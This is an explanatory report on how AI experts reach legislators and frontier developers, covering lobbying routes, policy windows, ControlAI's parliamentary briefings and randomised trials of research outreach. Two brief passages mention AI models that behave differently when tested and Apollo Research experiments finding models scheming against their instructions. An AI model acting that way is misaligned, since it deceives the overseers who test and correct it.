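# How technical experts influence AI developers and regulators: official channels and public media

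## Who decides, which routes reach them, and what counts as influence

Governments and companies make the decisions that shape artificial intelligence (AI). Many of the decision-makers have never built an AI system, so they rely on technical experts. These are people with research or engineering knowledge of AI, whether they work for a university, a company, a nonprofit or a government body. Some brief legislators, answer official consultations, sit on panels or test new models under contract. Others write for newspapers, sign open letters or resign publicly, as a researcher at the AI company Anthropic did in September 2026.

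Political scientists have studied lobbying for decades, mostly by trade associations and campaign groups. They call private persuasion of officials inside lobbying, and campaigns that mobilise the public outside lobbying. Siar (2023), in *The challenges and approaches of measuring research impact and influence*, reports the same split for research institutes, with advice and negotiation on an "inside track" and public campaigns on an "outside track". For technical experts, the equivalents are the official channel, which reaches decision-makers through meetings, employment, contracts, consultations or appointed panels, and the public route, which tries to influence them through an audience.

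### The people who decide

Legislators vote on laws, but their aides read the proposals, screen requests for meetings and draft much of the text. After a law passes, agency officials turn it into detailed rules. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) explains that a US agency generally has to publish a proposed rule, invite written comments and consider them before issuing the final version. Legislative aides, civil servants and agency specialists are mid-ranking officials, who draft, screen or apply decisions but are not the politicians who answer for them.

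The other decision-makers work at frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Executives there decide what to train and when to release it. Safety teams write the tests and the rules for how a model should behave, and are usually the people outside experts meet.

Expertise and self-interest overlap in this field. *Lost in Translation* (2025) describes officials who rely on the academics and business leaders who developed AI or invested in it, many of whom work for or have ties to its major suppliers. This risks regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the companies they are meant to regulate. Large companies also have what Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, calls structural power, which few individual experts share. Officials consider where a firm might invest, even if nobody from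 the firm asks them for anything.

### The routes

Seven routes connect technical experts to these people. Each can touch some stages of a policy more easily than others.

| Route | Type | Who it reaches | Stages it can touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contact: meetings, briefings, testimony | Official | Legislators and their aides | Agenda, drafting, adoption |
| Work inside government | Official | Senior officials, as colleagues | Drafting, implementation |
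| Written comments on proposed rules | Official | Agency staff who write the rule | Drafting of the rule, which is also implementation of the law behind it |
| Appointed panels | Official | Ministers, agency heads and their staff | Agenda, drafting, sometimes implementation |
| Work with developers as employee, tester or adviser | Official | Safety teams and, through them, executives | Drafting and implementation of company policy |
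| Public pressure on developers | Public | Executives, often by way of staff, customers or investors | Agenda and adoption of company policy |
| Press coverage and open letters | Public | Legislators and ministers, by way of journalists and voters | Mainly agenda |

A single expert may use several routes in the same week. The last column shows only which stages a route can reach. On the route through developers, for example, an academic lab had outside experts draft rules for how a language model should treat users in high-stakes conversations, for *PolicyPad* (2025). The experts produced new and usable policies, but that doesn't mean a developer will adopt them.

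### Policy stages and policy windows

Agenda-setting determines which problems get attention, drafting determines what the text says, adoption determines whether it passes, and implementation determines how officials apply it. Company policies go through the same stages. For example, a safety team might draft a requirement that outsiders test each model before release, the chief executive might approve it, and engineers might then work out how much testing is enough.

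Real decisions do not follow the stages in order. Cairney (2018), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, calls the rational policy cycle "the biggest work of fiction in policy studies". The stages are still worth separating because the number of people with a say changes between them. Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, reviews a model in which many people help set the agenda, only formal authorities make the decision, and participation widens again at implementation. Studying a single stage can miss influence exerted at another. Dür points out that when a proposal passes a legislature without any lobbying, interest groups may have shaped it before it arrived.

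The best-known account of timing in policymaking comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, who published it in 1984. He described three streams that run through a political system more or less independently. The problem stream contains the conditions people have come to see as problems for government, the policy stream contains the proposals specialists have worked out, and the politics stream contains elections, interest groups and the public mood. A crisis or a change of government can open a policy window, a short period when the three streams come together and a decision that was blocked becomes possible.

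Cairney stresses that attention jumps from issue to issue while workable solutions take years or decades to develop, so an expert who starts writing a proposal after a disaster has started too late. On this view, politics consists largely of finding problems for solutions that already exist. Drafting a bill before anyone wants it can therefore matter more than the speech that gets it noticed. This is hard to show in any one case, because most such drafts never get a window of opportunity.

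Signé cites later research by Thomas Birkland in which a dramatic event did not open a policy window by itself. Much depended on whether the public already cared, whether the cause and the harm were clear, and whether organised groups were ready to act. Other scholars in Signé's review separate an agenda window, which yields a proposal or perhaps only a commitment to act, from a decision window, in which party numbers and veto powers determine whether anything passes. An expert who succeeds in the agenda window may have little to offer in the decision window, where the work is bargaining.

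Kingdon likened the people who push ideas in the US federal government to surfers waiting for a big wave, but Cairney finds that in smaller countries and subnational governments they can sometimes create the wave themselves. If this holds for AI, a researcher should expect the same effort to have more influence in a state legislature than in Congress.

### What decision-makers do with expertise

Once officials have an expert's work in hand, they may use it in quite different ways. Carol Weiss, an American scholar of research and government, is the usual starting point. Weiss (1979), in *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, set out seven ways of thinking about the use of research, and three terms now do most of the work:

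- Instrumental use: the research settles a choice. An agency requires developers to report any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and takes the figure from an expert's calculation.
- Conceptual use: the research changes how officials understand a problem. An aide who thought of AI risk as a matter of biased software starts to worry about models that behave differently when someone is testing them.
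- Symbolic use: the research justifies a choice that officials have already made. A minister who opposes a bill finds a paper that doubts it, and quotes the paper.

These categories are hard to separate in practice. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) credits Weiss with a somewhat different list, which separates tactical use from use that a law imposes, and concludes that officials probably cannot say exactly which kind of use they are making. Amara, Ouimet and Landry (2004), in *New Evidence on Instrumental, Conceptual, and Symbolic Utilization of University Research*, surveyed 833 government officials and found instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use occurring together.

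Experts tend to hope for instrumental use, but it seems to be the exception. Conaway, a former research chief at the Massachusetts education department, quotes Weiss's earlier observation that officials use research mainly to orient themselves to problems. As a rough gauge, the National Research Council reports that US programmes that had to be based on evidence of effectiveness received less than 0.2 percent of nonmilitary discretionary spending in fiscal 2011.

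Conceptual use is slow and leaves few traces. Siar cites an estimate that research takes 17 years on average to reach policy and practice, and adds that by then a body of work has usually shifted opinion, so no single study or author can take the credit. Conceptual use can also spread mistakes. Weiss warned that ideas which seep into government are often oversimplified or wrong, and called the result "endarkenment". Symbolic use can do more good than its reputation suggests, because once a politician argues from evidence, opponents have to answer with evidence.

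Experts' aims also matter. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Roger Pielke, an American scholar of science policy, distinguishes issue advocates, who try to narrow the range of choices, often to one preferred outcome, from honest brokers, who try to clarify the choices and sometimes add new ones. His scheme also includes pure scientists, who stay out of politics, and science arbiters, who answer factual questions when asked. On AI, an advocate might urge a legislator to license frontier developers, while a broker would lay out the likely results of licensing, liability, accident reporting and leaving the law alone.

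Pielke regards advocacy as basic to democracy but criticizes "stealth" advocates, who present political preferences as scientific findings. Pielke also doubts that one person can be an honest broker on a contested subject, since nobody knows everything relevant and everyone has biases, and would leave the job to committees.

The roles are easier to define than to observe. Tran and colleagues applied them to organisations that comment on US AI policy and described civil society groups as honest brokers because these groups cite many kinds of sources. That inference is weak, because a group can cite many kinds of sources and still argue for a single outcome, and the study did not record which options each comment supported.

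### Access and influence

An expert has access when a decision-maker gives them a hearing, and influence when the decision would have been different without their action. People often cite access as proof of influence.

Suppose a legislature is working on a bill that would make frontier developers report serious accidents. A researcher meets the sponsor's aide three times to argue for a 24-hour deadline, and the bill passes with that deadline. She had access, but if the aide had already copied the figure from an older cybersecurity law, her meetings changed nothing. If a company's lobbyist had almost persuaded the aide to drop the deadline and her visits kept it in, she had influence, even though the bill reads the same. An engineer who never met the aide could have influence without access, for example by publishing a blog post that led the aide to rewrite the definition of "accident".

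In what Dür calls counteractive lobbying, a group can have a large effect while seeming to gain nothing. The opposite error, seeing influence where there is none, is at least as common. *Does Access Lead to Influence?*, a paper on interest groups in the European Union, notes that scholars treat access and influence as closely related but separate, and that the link between them may be spurious. This could happen if officials prefer to meet people who already agree with them.

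### How much each kind of evidence can show

Any claim that an expert influenced a bill involves comparing it with the bill that would have passed without the expert, which nobody can observe. Researchers have four main ways to estimate the difference. Randomised trials give the strongest evidence of cause, followed by statistical studies of many decisions, then case studies that trace how a decision was made, then self-reports. This order resembles the Maryland Scientific Methods Scale, a five-level ranking of evaluation designs with randomised trials at the top. The *Counterfactuals for Research and Innovation Evaluation Report* (2024) from UKRI, the main British public funder of research, used that scale to choose its evidence and concentrated on studies at level 3 or above, which include a proper comparison group.

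Randomised trials use chance to decide which officials receive an expert's attention, so later differences between the two groups are very likely the result of that attention. *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved* (Crowley, Scott and colleagues) randomised outreach to congressional offices and measured staff attitudes and the wording of bills, though not the passage of laws. Siar, following earlier work, holds that experiments do not suit the study of policy influence because an acceptable comparison is so hard to construct, but that is too pessimistic for some outcomes, as this study shows. Researchers can randomise meetings and briefings but not a scandal or a famous scientist's resignation, and few trials run long enough to detect slow conceptual use.

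**Statistical studies of many decisions.** These compare what each group wanted with what it got. Dür describes one version, by Gerald Schneider and Konstantin Baltz, which covered 15 European Commission proposals in four countries. Let G be a group's ideal position on some scale, M₀ the position from which the responsible ministry started, and M₁ the final national position. The group's influence is then

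|G − M₀| − |G − M₁|

If a group wants 10, the ministry opens at 4 and the government ends at 7, the gap between the group's position and the government's shrinks from 6 to 3, giving a score of 3. The method can detect influence that nobody saw, including secret lobbying, and the results generalise if the study covers enough well-chosen decisions.

The score does not easily separate influence from luck. A group whose wishes match public opinion will look powerful. The researcher who saved the 24-hour deadline would score zero, and so would a group that had helped put a sympathetic minister in office, because the government's position did not move in either case. The score also does not show which route the influence took, which is a serious gap for anyone who wants to compare routes.

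In a traced case study, a researcher reconstructs one decision step by step from drafts, documents and interviews. A good one can rule out rival explanations and show which route the expert's idea took. But much persuasion happens in private, and Dür warns that researchers may mistake a lack of records for a lack of influence. Case studies also tend to cover publicized, contested decisions, so they are a poor guide to ordinary ones.

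*Looking both ways* (Newson, King and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 144 studies of health research and policy. About half began with a piece of research and the rest began with a policy. Tracing forward from the research can miss other influences on the policy and overstate what the research did. Tracing backward from the decision usually gives a more accurate picture, though it may not isolate the part that any one expert played. When experts' organisations describe their own influence, they nearly always trace forward.

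Self-reports from surveys and interviews cost little to collect and are sometimes the only way to learn that an official's thinking has changed, but they record perceptions. Lobbyists have reason to exaggerate their influence to their members and play it down in front of their rivals, and officials like to say that no one sways them. Dür notes that in European trade policy, campaign groups complain that business has all the influence, while business lobbyists complain about the power of campaign groups. Honest witnesses also forget, according to Monash University's *How can we know that research findings are getting used in decision-making?*

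Dür judges that case tracing tends to understate influence and that comparing wishes with outcomes tends to overstate it, so a finding supported by both methods deserves more trust than a finding supported by only one. If an expert's wording appears in a dated draft but not in the one before it, however, those two drafts are better evidence about that clause than any correlation across a hundred bills.

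## Direct contact with legislators and their staff

Researchers have tested direct contact in randomised trials, but the trials described here concern child welfare, the pandemic and local taxes, not AI. The accounts of AI briefings come from the people who gave them.

Two of those accounts are detailed enough to show how a briefing works. In May and June 2023 Akash Wasil, then at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US nonprofit, had 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff. Wasil, who writes as Orpheus, discusses them in an interview, *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* (Orpheus and hath). In Britain, Leticia García Martínez of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), briefed more than 70 parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García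 Martínez, 2025) sets out her method.

### Choosing offices and reaching the right person

Experts who want to brief legislators first have to decide whom to approach. García Martínez started with parliamentarians who had already shown an interest in AI, which helped but was slow and reached few people. She then wrote to members with no known interest, and more of them accepted than she expected. Wasil sent one mass email to congressional staff who handled technology policy. Some universities choose aides by the committee they work for and bring them together in a group. For example, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology invited an aide on the House science committee to an AI seminar for senior congressional staff (House Committee on Ethics, 2026).

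In Congress, an aide usually reads the email. Wasil ranks the posts in a typical office, from most to least influential, as chief of staff, legislative director, legislative assistant, legislative correspondent, and then interns and fellows, some of whom are scientists on placement. The ranking varies because each member runs their office differently and may trust an intern on a technical subject. Most of Wasil's meetings were with legislative assistants and correspondents, and a few were with legislative directors. Crowley and colleagues, who ran the congressional trial described below, surveyed a similar group, in which 36 respondents were legislative assistants and only two were chiefs of staff.

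British offices are smaller. A member of the House of Commons (an MP) has three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords have none. ControlAI therefore mostly briefs the politicians themselves. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, counts 140 first briefings up to February 2026, of which 126 were with parliamentarians and 14 with staff alone. British politicians can support a position on the spot, whereas an American aide has to persuade a boss first. But they often have nobody free to work on it afterwards, while the aide can work on the text of a bill.

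Wasil's short email named CAIS, described its work in a line or two, and mentioned that he was helping to write a response to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency that had asked for comments on holding AI companies accountable. He was impressed by how many aides replied, and thinks he could not have had as many meetings on another subject, because AI was suddenly prominent and few offices knew much about it. García Martínez stresses persistence, because a parliamentarian who ignores two emails has probably not read them. Some thanked her for writing again. She also ends each meeting by asking which colleague might be interested, and asks for an introduction if she can't reach that person herself.

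### The meeting

Wasil usually began by asking whether the aide had questions about AI, but most preferred that he start. He introduced CAIS, said he was working on global security risks from advanced AI, outlined his ideas for regulation and took questions. Some aides wanted to hear more about extinction. Others asked about deepfakes, how to regulate without slowing innovation, or how to avoid losing to China. Many wanted basic facts, such as what a large language model is and how many companies build the most advanced ones.

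García Martínez found the same gap in Britain, where she estimated that 80 to 85 percent of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using ChatGPT for simple tasks. She therefore replaces terms such as "AGI" and "frontier systems" with descriptions of what they mean. She also wants politicians to be able to repeat her argument, because those who back a campaign will have to explain why. She often says that AI is "grown, not built", meaning that engineers train a system on large amounts of data, and nobody writes its abilities line by line or can tell how it works just by inspecting it.

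She opens by quoting a one-sentence statement that CAIS published in 2023, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and hands over the list of Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company chief executives who signed it. If she said on her own authority that AI could wipe out humanity, she would have to prove it at once, and she felt she lacked the standing to do so. Wasil helped draft the statement and used it in his own meetings once it was public. He later guessed that helping to draft it had more than a hundred times the impact of many other things he did. Because both of them used a public statement in private briefings, it is hard to credit either route alone with what followed.

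After the opening, she uses evidence that bears on a politician's concerns. Press cuttings show that the public is paying attention, and members often ask to keep them. A YouGov poll commissioned by ControlAI found 87 percent support in Britain for making developers prove their systems safe before release. She compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, which must be shown to be safe before use. She also cites experiments in which Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models, found models scheming against their instructions.

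Some listeners answer that chief executives exaggerate the danger to attract investment. She replies that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists who signed, left Google to speak freely, and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to do the same. One parliamentarian was sure that a company's board would stop a dangerous project, so she asked whether boards always prevent harm. She advises finding the assumption behind a vague "that won't happen" before arguing with it.

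The two briefers differed in how blunt they were. Wasil listed loss of control over AI among other dangers and rarely made it the main point, though he later said he would give it more weight if he did the meetings again. ControlAI mentioned extinction in the first sentence of the statement it asked members to sign. Staff and MPs who saw an early version predicted that nobody would sign a statement containing that word, but more than 100 parliamentarians have since signed. It is unclear whether milder wording would have won more signatures or more useful ones.

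### The request and the follow-up

Legislators' offices want to know what they are being asked to do. Many aides asked Wasil for draft legislation, because they expect outsiders with a regulatory idea to have a short version written like a bill. He didn't have one, and his ideas for a licensing system were in a response of more than 20 pages to the agency. He concluded that he should have brought a bill, a one-page summary and business cards.

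ControlAI makes a smaller request, asking politicians to sign a statement. Its British statement repeats the 2023 warning, says that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. Signing is quick, public and easy to count, and it puts the issue on the agenda without settling the text of any law. It can also leave a politician unsure what to do next. One interrupted García Martínez to say that they could go home "very aware and still not know what to do", and since then she has raised practical next steps earlier in the conversation.

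Staff are courteous to everyone, so both briefers distrust praise and look for follow-up that takes effort. Wasil sent his finished response to everyone he had met and wrote personally to the most engaged. A minority sent back questions or drafts, introduced him to colleagues, or wanted to work on proposals. Two of the introductions led to contact with members of Congress. About 10 percent of the offices were considering introducing legislation or taking a leading part in someone else's. He counted roughly four staff members who cared a great deal about extinction risk and were well placed to advance a bill.

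Wasil found these four people in 50 to 70 meetings. That is a low yield if he aimed to persuade Congress, which he doesn't claim to have done. He thinks most of the value lay in finding and getting to know them, so that he would know whom to call about a particular bill. He also found that Congress passes few bills on any subject, for procedural reasons. Many aides told him they were glad someone was worrying about extinction but had no plans to work on it themselves.

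### ControlAI's results

García Martínez reports in her first account that one in three of the lawmakers she met agreed to back the campaign publicly. Just over a third of those she met were MPs, a similar share sat in the Lords, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

The first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win, since they had no colleagues to point to. The number then grew steadily to between 40 and 50. After that, she says in her later account, supporters began introducing other members and each new signature took less work. Constituents also wrote to their representatives through an email tool on ControlAI's website.

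The total had reached 125 by 5 May 2026, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a post by lgonza and a co-writer. About three full-time staff did the British parliamentary work. According to the post, 48.5 percent of briefed politicians who were not already supporters when the meeting began went on to sign, well above the one in three of a year earlier. The pitch may have improved, but later meetings also came more often through friendly colleagues, who are likely to introduce people they expect to agree.

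The Lords then held two debates on superintelligence and extinction risk. In March 2026 a cross-party group of MPs proposed amending a cybersecurity bill to let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Alex Sobel, an MP who supports ControlAI, drafted the amendment with ControlAI's input, and 11 other MPs co-sponsored it. The amendment is better evidence of influence than the signatures because its wording can be traced, but it is evidence only about drafting, since the Commons had not considered it when lgonza wrote.

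ControlAI has since taken the method abroad. Miotti (2026), who leads the organisation, reported in March that it had briefed a total of 279 lawmakers, and more than 90 congressional offices in the United States. On its page about US work, ControlAI says it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025 and helped citizens send more than 195,000 messages to elected officials. According to lgonza, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff did the American briefings in about nine months and met 18 members of Congress in person. These figures measure access and do not include the share of American offices that changed a position, co-sponsored a bill or signed anything.

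In Canada, one ControlAI employee met about 100 lawmakers in a similar period. Miotti says this work led to a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence, where he and several outside researchers testified. A hearing is a larger result than a signature because it puts experts in front of a whole committee, but both belong to the agenda-setting stage.

To judge whether 125 signatures is a lot, lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. They disclose that they both belong to a community that some ControlAI staff founded and that still collaborates with ControlAI. They also disclose that ControlAI commented on the draft. Four of the campaigns are similar enough to compare directly, using monthly rates calculated from their totals.

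| Campaign | Lawmakers signed | Duration | Signatures per month | What they signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, from 2024 | 125, in all UK legislatures | 16 months | 7.8 | Statement on extinction risk and binding AI rules |
| People's Pledge, from 2011 | 87 MPs | About 12 months | 7.3 | Support for a referendum on EU membership |
| Big Ask (Friends of the Earth), from 2005 | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 9.8 | Parliamentary motion for a climate law |
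| Zero Hour, from 2020 | 246 MPs and peers | About 5.5 years | 3.7 | Support for a climate and nature bill |

The paper concludes that ControlAI is at or near the top for speed, with a newer issue and fewer contacts than the others. But its total includes 32 members of devolved legislatures, and the 93 at Westminster are split almost equally between MPs and peers. That is about 47 MPs in 16 months, or three a month, less than half the rate of the People's Pledge.

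The Big Ask campaign shows that signatures can lead to legislation. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after the campaign began, and Parliament passed it in 2008. The campaign also got around 200,000 people to write to their MPs, so its success is not evidence that briefings alone work.

Lawmakers who sign often don't control the decision. In Britain the government decides which major bills go forward, and ministers hear mostly from industry. In official disclosures from the last quarter of 2024 through 2025, lgonza and the co-author counted 530 ministerial meetings on AI with industry and other pro-AI organisations, and about one with ControlAI. They warn that the comparison is not like-for-like, because ControlAI's campaign is aimed at ordinary members of Parliament, not ministers.

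### The missing comparison group

None of these figures shows what the same politicians would have done without a briefing. This matters less for the signatures than for what comes after them. Hardly any MP would sign a campaign statement that nobody had shown them, so ControlAI's contact almost certainly caused most of the signatures, though the meetings may not have been necessary. If the 48.5 percent rate applies to roughly 160 meetings, about 78 of the 125 signatures would have come from meetings, and the rest by email or before a meeting began.

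It is much less certain whether signers now speak, vote or propose laws differently. Politicians who accept a 45-minute meeting about AI are probably more concerned than those who ignore the email, and might have raised the subject anyway. Concern was also rising for other reasons, and García Martínez herself names two, the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development.

The trend is even clearer in the United States. Segerie (2026) reports in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* that about 40 current members of Congress had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control by mid-2026, up from a handful in early 2023, and that the number doubled roughly every five and a half months. Much of that period came before ControlAI's first American briefings. Comparing the same offices before and after a briefing would therefore show more concern afterwards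 even if the briefing had no effect.

Comparing briefed with unbriefed members is only a partial solution, because members talk to each other. If a supporter persuades a colleague who never met ControlAI, that colleague counts as unbriefed, which makes the briefings seem less effective than they were.

ControlAI could run a better study, because it already writes to large numbers of strangers. It could put the offices it has not contacted in random order, write to half of them now and the rest six months later, and count the speeches, questions and amendments from both halves during those six months. The comparison has to include everyone in the first half, even those who never reply, or it will again be biased towards willing participants. Randomising by party group or region would keep close colleagues in the same half, which would reduce the problem of members persuading each other.

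### The congressional trial

Crowley and colleagues ran a randomised trial of the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, a programme they tested with the US Congress on policy for children and families. An earlier pilot had matched researchers with ten congressional offices and produced 79 requests for evidence, according to *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact*. *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together* (Crowley and Scott, 2023) explains that the pilot showed demand but did not show that the programme improved the use of research, so the team decided to randomise.

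The programme's trained staff first interview congressional aides about their goals and the evidence they need. They then assemble a group of researchers with the right expertise and teach them how Congress works and what counts as lobbying. Small teams meet the offices that match their knowledge and agree on next steps. Afterwards, the researchers answer requests for briefs, testimony or comments on a bill's wording, but they do not lobby.

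The team randomly assigned the 96 offices that agreed to take part to receive either the programme or links to public, research-based resources. It also randomly assigned 226 researchers to either the programme or an ordinary training course in policy engagement. It surveyed aides and researchers at the start, from January 2019, and again about six months later. It also coded every bill on children and families that the offices introduced for references to research.

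In the six months after the programme started, the offices introduced 2,029 bills and resolutions. Of these, 405 concerned children and families, and 108 of those (27 percent) contained research language. Crowley and colleagues report that 23.3 percent more programme offices than comparison offices introduced a bill with such language. This figure compares the number of offices, not the number of bills. Programme offices were also 20.8 percent less likely to introduce bills without research language. The two groups were about equally likely to introduce a bill on children and families, and had not differed in the six months before the trial.

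The size of the effect is easier to judge in offices. Crowley and colleagues say that 65.22 percent of the sample introduced at least one bill with research language. That matches 60 offices out of 92, so four of the 96 apparently dropped out of the count. Suppose that the two groups had 46 offices each. The 23.3 percent can then mean two things:

- As a relative increase, about 33 programme offices and 27 comparison offices introduced such a bill, a gap of six offices.
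- As a gap in percentage points, about 35 programme offices and 25 comparison offices did so, a gap of ten.

In a simple test of the counts, a gap of six among 92 offices could easily arise by chance, while a gap of ten probably would not. The team's own statistical model may be more sensitive, but a difference of a few offices still determines whether the result is solid or doubtful. The study is therefore promising evidence that a briefing programme can change the wording of bills, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much.

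The survey results were weaker. Aides in programme offices rated the value of research for understanding issues 7 percent higher than the comparison group did (p = 0.04). The two groups did not detectably differ in how much they valued research for designing a policy directly (p = 0.77) or for defending or attacking an existing proposal (p = 0.36). The higher rating for understanding issues, found within six months, is an early sign of the conceptual use that Weiss described.

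The programme also affected the researchers. Those who took the ordinary course became less active with policymakers over the period and their knowledge of the lobbying rules fell, while those in the programme stayed as active as before and learned more. Experts often give up on Congress, so organised support may help partly by keeping them involved.

Research language in a bill is a loose measure of the bill's quality. The coders counted a bill whether it cited a finding or merely called for a study. Crowley and Scott later argued that the quality of the terms matters, and looked separately at bills that refer to specific study designs, such as randomised trials. They also report similar results for substance abuse, human trafficking and state legislation. But the trial did not follow bills to a vote, and most die long before one. An office can also cite research in support of a poor policy.

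The result may not carry over to AI for two further reasons. Frontier developers have money and lobbyists to defend their interests, while child welfare policy faces no opposing industry of comparable size. The programme's researchers also asked offices what they wanted to know and promoted no proposal of their own, which in Pielke's terms makes them closer to honest brokers than to advocates. ControlAI, by contrast, chooses the subject and makes its own request. The trial supports the claim that researchers who serve an office's existing goals can get evidence into its bills, but it gives little reason to think that they can change those goals.

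### Emails to state legislators and a briefing for mayors

Personal meetings take a lot of staff time, so other researchers tested whether emails would work instead. During the pandemic, Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023), in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, randomly assigned 3,034 members of health committees in US state and territorial legislatures to receive emails and 1,016 to receive none. Over about a year, the first group and their staff got up to 75 short messages, each under a researcher's name, with a link to a one- or two-page fact sheet and an offer to answer questions.

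Scott and colleagues then searched the legislators' public social media posts for research language about COVID-19 and found 24 percent more of it in the email group. Posts with technical terms, such as names of statistical methods, rose by 67 percent, and posts with concepts drawn from research rose by 28 percent. Despite the overall increase, posts about creating or sharing new knowledge fell by 31 percent.

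Each mailing led to an average of two substantial exchanges, such as a meeting or a request to testify. The total was at most about 150 in a year of work with more than 3,000 offices. Email is a cheap way to seek access to legislators, but it produces very few such exchanges per recipient.

The emails may have changed how legislators talked without changing a decision, since a post is easier to write than a law. Scott and colleagues cite a more relevant earlier experiment, in which legislators who received a nonpartisan technical briefing on a bill were 60 percent more likely to support it. The experts in that experiment briefed legislators on an existing bill, which its supporters had already put on the agenda.

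The content of a message matters too, and its effect can depend on the legislator's party. In *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2022) sent two emails to 6,509 state legislators about child maltreatment and its effects on mental health and drug use. They randomised by state, so that colleagues would not compare different versions. Legislators received national figures, figures for their own state, or their state's figures plus the cost to its public services.

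For the first email, 22.8 percent of legislators opened the version with costs, 14.8 percent opened the version with state figures alone, and 18.5 percent opened the national version. Adding costs seemed to help, but the differences between versions disappeared in models that accounted for the grouping of legislators by state, so the overall effect is uncertain.

The cost message raised opening rates among Democrats but not among Republicans. In an earlier survey of state legislators that Purtle and colleagues cite, however, Republicans were especially likely to call economic evidence important. What officials say they want is therefore a weak guide to what they will read. No version of the email led more legislators to click through to the policy brief or ask the researcher for advice, the steps that would turn an opened email into access to legislators.

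García Martínez reports that party made little difference to her meetings, and that personal background, such as training in computer science or having a child who works in technology, mattered more. Her finding and that of Purtle and colleagues can both be true. Child maltreatment already divided American legislators by party, with Democrats more likely to sponsor bills on it, while British parties had no clear position on AI risk when she began. She also met only people who had agreed to see her, whereas Purtle and colleagues counted everyone who received the email.

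*How Research Affects Policy* (2021), by Jonas Hjort and colleagues, describes experiments in 2,150 Brazilian municipalities that tested whether learning about research changes officials' beliefs and policies. Mayors and other officials were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and they changed their beliefs once they had learned them. The researchers then told a randomly chosen group of mayors about research on sending taxpayers reminder letters, a cheap way to collect more tax. Those mayors' municipalities were 10 percentage points more likely to use the letters.

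That is strong evidence that information alone can change what a government does, under favourable conditions. A reminder letter costs little, raises money and has no organised opponents, and a mayor can introduce it without persuading a legislature. A law requiring tests before a frontier model's release has none of these advantages. The nearest equivalent in AI policy would be a small administrative choice that one official controls, such as adding a question to an incident report form. An expert with a narrow technical fix can probably expect more from a single briefing than an expert who wants a licensing law.

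### Researchers and advocates

People who work on AI risk disagree about whether their field employs enough people to brief legislators and their staff. When Wasil asked colleagues in AI governance for advice in 2023, the vast majority had never spoken to a congressional aide. Most thought briefing congressional staff was important and neglected, but one prominent figure told him not to do it.

The most quoted number in the dispute comes from Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that has since closed. In 2025 Green-Lowe estimated that the United States had 202.5 full-time AI governance researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers per advocate, a ratio people usually round to three to one.

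Green-Lowe built the count from organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles. Researchers, fellows and policy analysts formed one category, and government relations, communications and engagement staff formed the other. Green-Lowe split managers' and support staff's time between the two. The count left out government employees, most professors, technical safety researchers and groups based in Britain. Green-Lowe made some judgements quickly and did not publish the list of names, so nobody else can check the sorting.

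The ratio holds up fairly well under different counts. Green-Lowe left out the Center for AI Policy and Epoch AI, a research group. Adding the Center's ten people as advocates would lower the ratio to 3.1, while adding Epoch's 22 staff as researchers would raise it to 4.0. Green-Lowe also allowed for researchers who spend a tenth of their time on advocacy, at half the effectiveness of a specialist, and still got nearly three to one. The classification is more doubtful than the counts, because a policy analyst who spends a week each month in congressional offices is classed as a researcher.

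Green-Lowe argues that the ratio is wrong because research on AI policy has an effect only if someone takes it to a person with power, so its value grows with the number of people doing that. Green-Lowe adds that many offices lack basic knowledge that more papers would not supply. According to a passage that García Martínez quotes, at least five congressional offices were surprised to learn in December 2024 that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers.

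Segerie argues that the field should have as many advocates as researchers, or even three times as many. Segerie runs a think tank that does this kind of advocacy and says readers should discount the argument accordingly. Segerie also estimates that most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. Industry accounted for 84 of the 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023, civil society for 12 and academics for one. García Martínez cites a count of 299 US federal lobbyists at Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024, though they lobby on all their companies' interests, not only AI.

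Funders have a reason to prefer research over advocacy. According to *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down*, failed research mostly wastes effort, while failed advocacy can make AI policy partisan or lock in a bad law. Segerie answers that AI policy is already partisan and the current rules are already flawed. But both could get worse. None of the trials above tested for lasting harm from contact, so the evidence doesn't show how large the risk is.

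Other critics doubt that the field knows what to ask for. One reader of Segerie's article questioned whether today's best safety practices are sufficient, and another whether they would still work on future systems that keep learning after release. Segerie replied that companies are not applying even the cheap measures, and that applying them would show whether they suffice. Many people's views on advocacy depend on this question. Those who think the known measures would remove much of the danger will want more advocates, while those who think the main technical problems are unsolved will see less point in persuading legislators to require the measures.

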